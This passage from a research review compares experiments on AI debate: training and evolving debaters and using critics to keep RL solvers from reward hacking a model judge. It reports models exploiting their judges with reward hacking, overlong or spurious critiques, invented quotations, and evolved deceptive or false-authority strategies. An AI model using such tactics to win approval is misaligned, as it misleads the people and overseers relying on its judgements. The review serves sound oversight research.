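However, GPT-4-Base may have been bad at selecting drafts, given its extreme positional bias. The researchers also reused the ratings from the original tournament, although a different selector could have changed how persuasive each debater was.

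Optimising debaters to persuade a model judge may not have the same effect on human judges either. People were about equally accurate whether they judged debates between two copies of Claude 2.1 or two copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo, although the models' ratings of 79 and −60 mean that Claude should win about 69% of debates against GPT-3.5-Turbo before a model judge. This is only indirect evidence that different things persuade people and models, because people only judged each model arguing against itself.

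### Training debaters by self-play

In their tournament, Khan and colleagues only selected or revised the debaters' arguments, so the debaters did not learn from their wins. Arnesen and colleagues instead trained their debater, Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. They first fine-tuned it on transcripts of earlier debates, then had it use verified quotes to argue against copies of itself about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see.

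At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's reward was the judge's average final confidence in the debater's answer across the debates that followed from it. The researchers trained the model to prefer the speech with the higher reward.

Their method adapts *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which normally uses only the information that one text is better than another. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. For speeches with rewards $r_0$ and $r_1$, the model should prefer the first with probability

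$$
\frac{1}{1 + e^{-7(r_0 - r_1)}}
$$

If one speech leaves the judge 70% confident and the other 50%, the target is 80%. If the figures are 52% and 50%, the target is about 53%, so the model learns little from near ties.

The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had fine-tuned on human verdicts. Without this training, it was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time. The judge was more capable than the debaters and was weak only because it couldn't read the story.

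Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by four percentage points. Consultants trained without an opponent also became more convincing, with their win rate rising from 36% to 50%, but judge accuracy did not improve.

Arnesen and colleagues report a p-value below one in a million for the four-point gain, which is too small to come from one debate per question. Four points is about 17 of the 433 test questions, and even if 17 verdicts improved and none got worse, the p-value would be about 15 in a million. The test must therefore use several judgements per question, and if it treats them as independent, it overstates the certainty of the gain.

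After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. The consultants quoted 70% fewer, though this change was barely significant, and almost everything they quoted in their second speech was repeated from their first. Having an opponent therefore seems to lead a model to use more evidence. The additional quotations may not have been well chosen, since nearly doubling the quoted text came with a gain of only four points.

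The debaters' skills also transferred to another judge. Their win rates with the trained judge and with an untrained GPT-4o judge had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had learned what convinced the trained judge in particular.

### Two one-sided cases

Arnesen and colleagues also tested how much of debate's advantage comes from the debaters responding to each other. They gave the judge speeches from two consultants, one arguing for each answer, who had never seen each other's arguments.

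| What the judge read | Accuracy, averaged over training |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately, with the results averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between a single consultant and a debate came from showing the judge a case for each answer together. At most two came from rebuttal, and even those may reflect the debaters' different training. Evidence for both answers therefore seems to have mattered more than rebuttal. However, Llama 3 8B is a small model and may be poor at rebuttal, so the result does not show that a judge would ignore good replies.

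### Evolving strategies instead of models

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) changed only the debaters' instructions. They began with 35 short strategies in seven families, including rationality, authority and deception, and pitted them against each other in debates about QuALITY stories for 20 generations. In each generation, they dropped the lower-rated half of nearly every family and had a language model write variations on the rest.

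The debaters and judges were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 32 or 72 billion parameters. The judge could not see the story, and there was no quote tool. The wrong answer was the next option in the dataset rather than the most tempting one, so the questions may have been easier than those in Khan and colleagues' experiments.

In a run with the smallest model and ten questions, strategies' Elo ratings correlated at 0.89 with judge accuracy on new questions. But one family consisted of deliberately inept strategies, and the researchers kept its losers instead of its winners. A group of very bad debaters can produce a high correlation even if ratings barely predict which competent strategies help the judge.

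In another run, with 100 questions, the deception family overtook the rationality family in the last two generations. Debaters can also use deceptive strategies to defend right answers, so this does not mean that the judge became less accurate. But the evolved prompts mostly instructed debaters to claim expertise and widespread agreement, neither of which is evidence about a story.

Reedi and colleagues then compared these strategies with others selected for helping the judge reach the right answer. They measured how much accuracy fell between the training questions and new ones. The difference was largest for the smallest model with only three training questions, where accuracy fell about 14 percentage points less with the persuasive strategies. With 100 training questions, the difference ranged from 3.2 points in favour of persuasion to 1.6 points against it.

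This comparison tends to favour persuasion because of how the strategies are chosen. If researchers choose strategies for their accuracy on three questions, some will have been chosen because they were lucky and will do worse on new questions. Strategies chosen for winning debates have less of this problem because they weren't selected for accuracy. The better evidence for persuasion is that the persuasive strategies were often at least as accurate as the others on new questions.

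### Reinforcement learning in mathematics

*Reward hacking* means earning a higher reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports reward hacking on ten programming questions, without training any model. Selecting the solution the judge rated highest from up to 20 attempts raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of correct solutions. Adding a critic removed the effect. With only ten questions, the small accuracy gains were not statistically significant.

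*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea with reinforcement learning on competition-style mathematics. One copy of a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved a problem, and another criticised the solution. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It saw the whole problem and the visible solution, and there was no quote tool.

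The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The standard baseline, *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), used the same judge without a critic.

As with majority voting, eight votes don't correct mistakes the judge makes every time, and a model can learn to exploit those mistakes. Carro and colleagues cite work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showing that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. A varied panel of judges may reduce the risk.

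To detect reward hacking, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the right answers:

$$
\text{MCC} = \frac{c - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}
$$

Here *p* is the share of solutions that are correct, *q* is the share that the judge approves, and *c* is the share that are both correct and approved. The MCC is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Suppose that 75 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves 70 of those and 10 wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.58. If the solver becomes more convincing and the judge then approves 74 correct and 22 wrong solutions, the solver's reward rises from 80% to 96% while the MCC falls to 0.24.

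The baseline's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC and the solver's accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy remained near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Solver's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known right answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on right answers:

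$$
\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45
$$

This measures the trained solver's accuracy, so it is not comparable with the 60% that Khan and colleagues report for a judge reading debates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the two-point gain less certain than it looks.

Maintaining accuracy as training continues is more useful than reaching a higher peak. A developer would need to know the right answers to stop the baseline's training at its peak, and would then not need a judge.

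### What kept the debaters in check

The judge was still open to exploitation with a critic present. In early experiments without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

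Instructions had little lasting effect. Critics told to confirm correct solutions eventually behaved like critics told to attack them, because both earned the same reward. The same effect helped the developers when solvers told to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. Telling a model to give wrong answers is a mild test, though, and a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might behave differently.

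Simply showing the judge two solutions side by side did not help, and the solver learned to exploit that judge faster than it exploited the baseline judge. Reading two cases together had helped Arnesen and colleagues' judge, but their consultants argued for opposing answers and had not trained against that format. Critics that did not train alongside the solver also did not help.

These experiments provide some of the first evidence that rebuttal can help a weak judge. The researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. With this judge, both the judge's MCC and the solver's accuracy stayed higher when the solver could answer the critic, and accuracy nearly matched that of debate with the standard judge. The extra turn did not help the standard judge. The results partly support the earlier suggestion that trained debaters might make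 better use of later rounds, although both sides still used tactics that exploited the weakened judge.

The judge can also limit what a critic learns. A critic learned to classify solutions correctly when the researchers rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

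Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a less favourable result. As Kenton, Janzer and colleagues describe it, training a Qwen3 model with a weaker judge made its mathematical solutions more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Wells, Velja and colleagues had limited how long the model could reason because it could already solve most of the problems. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, but the two studies differ in too many ways to identify why their critic did not increasingly exploit the judge.

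### Did verified quotes make the difference?

| Study | Task | How the researchers optimised debaters | Verified quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Hidden stories | Selecting or revising drafts | Yes |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Hidden stories | Training by self-play | Yes |
| Reedi and colleagues | Hidden stories | Evolving instructions | No |
| Gould and colleagues | Programming | Selecting solutions | No |
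| Wells and colleagues | Mathematics | Reinforcement learning | No |
| Kenton, Janzer and colleagues | Mathematics | Reinforcement learning | No |

In both studies with verified quotes, judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. The quote tool may explain this, because it makes invented evidence easy to spot, but these studies also optimised debaters less than the mathematics experiments did. Khan and colleagues selected from at most 32 drafts, and Arnesen and colleagues trained for two rounds on about 15,000 pairs of speeches. In the mathematics experiments, the judge's weaknesses did more harm as reinforcement learning continued, so debaters with verified quotes may not have been optimised enough to find their judges' weaknesses.

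Training debaters on hidden stories for much longer, with and without the quote tool, would distinguish between these explanations. The tool does not stop debaters from quoting selectively, and training would reinforce this whenever it convinced the judge. A similar check could also help in mathematics, where critics facing the weakened judge often made up quotations that a program could have checked against the problem and the solution.
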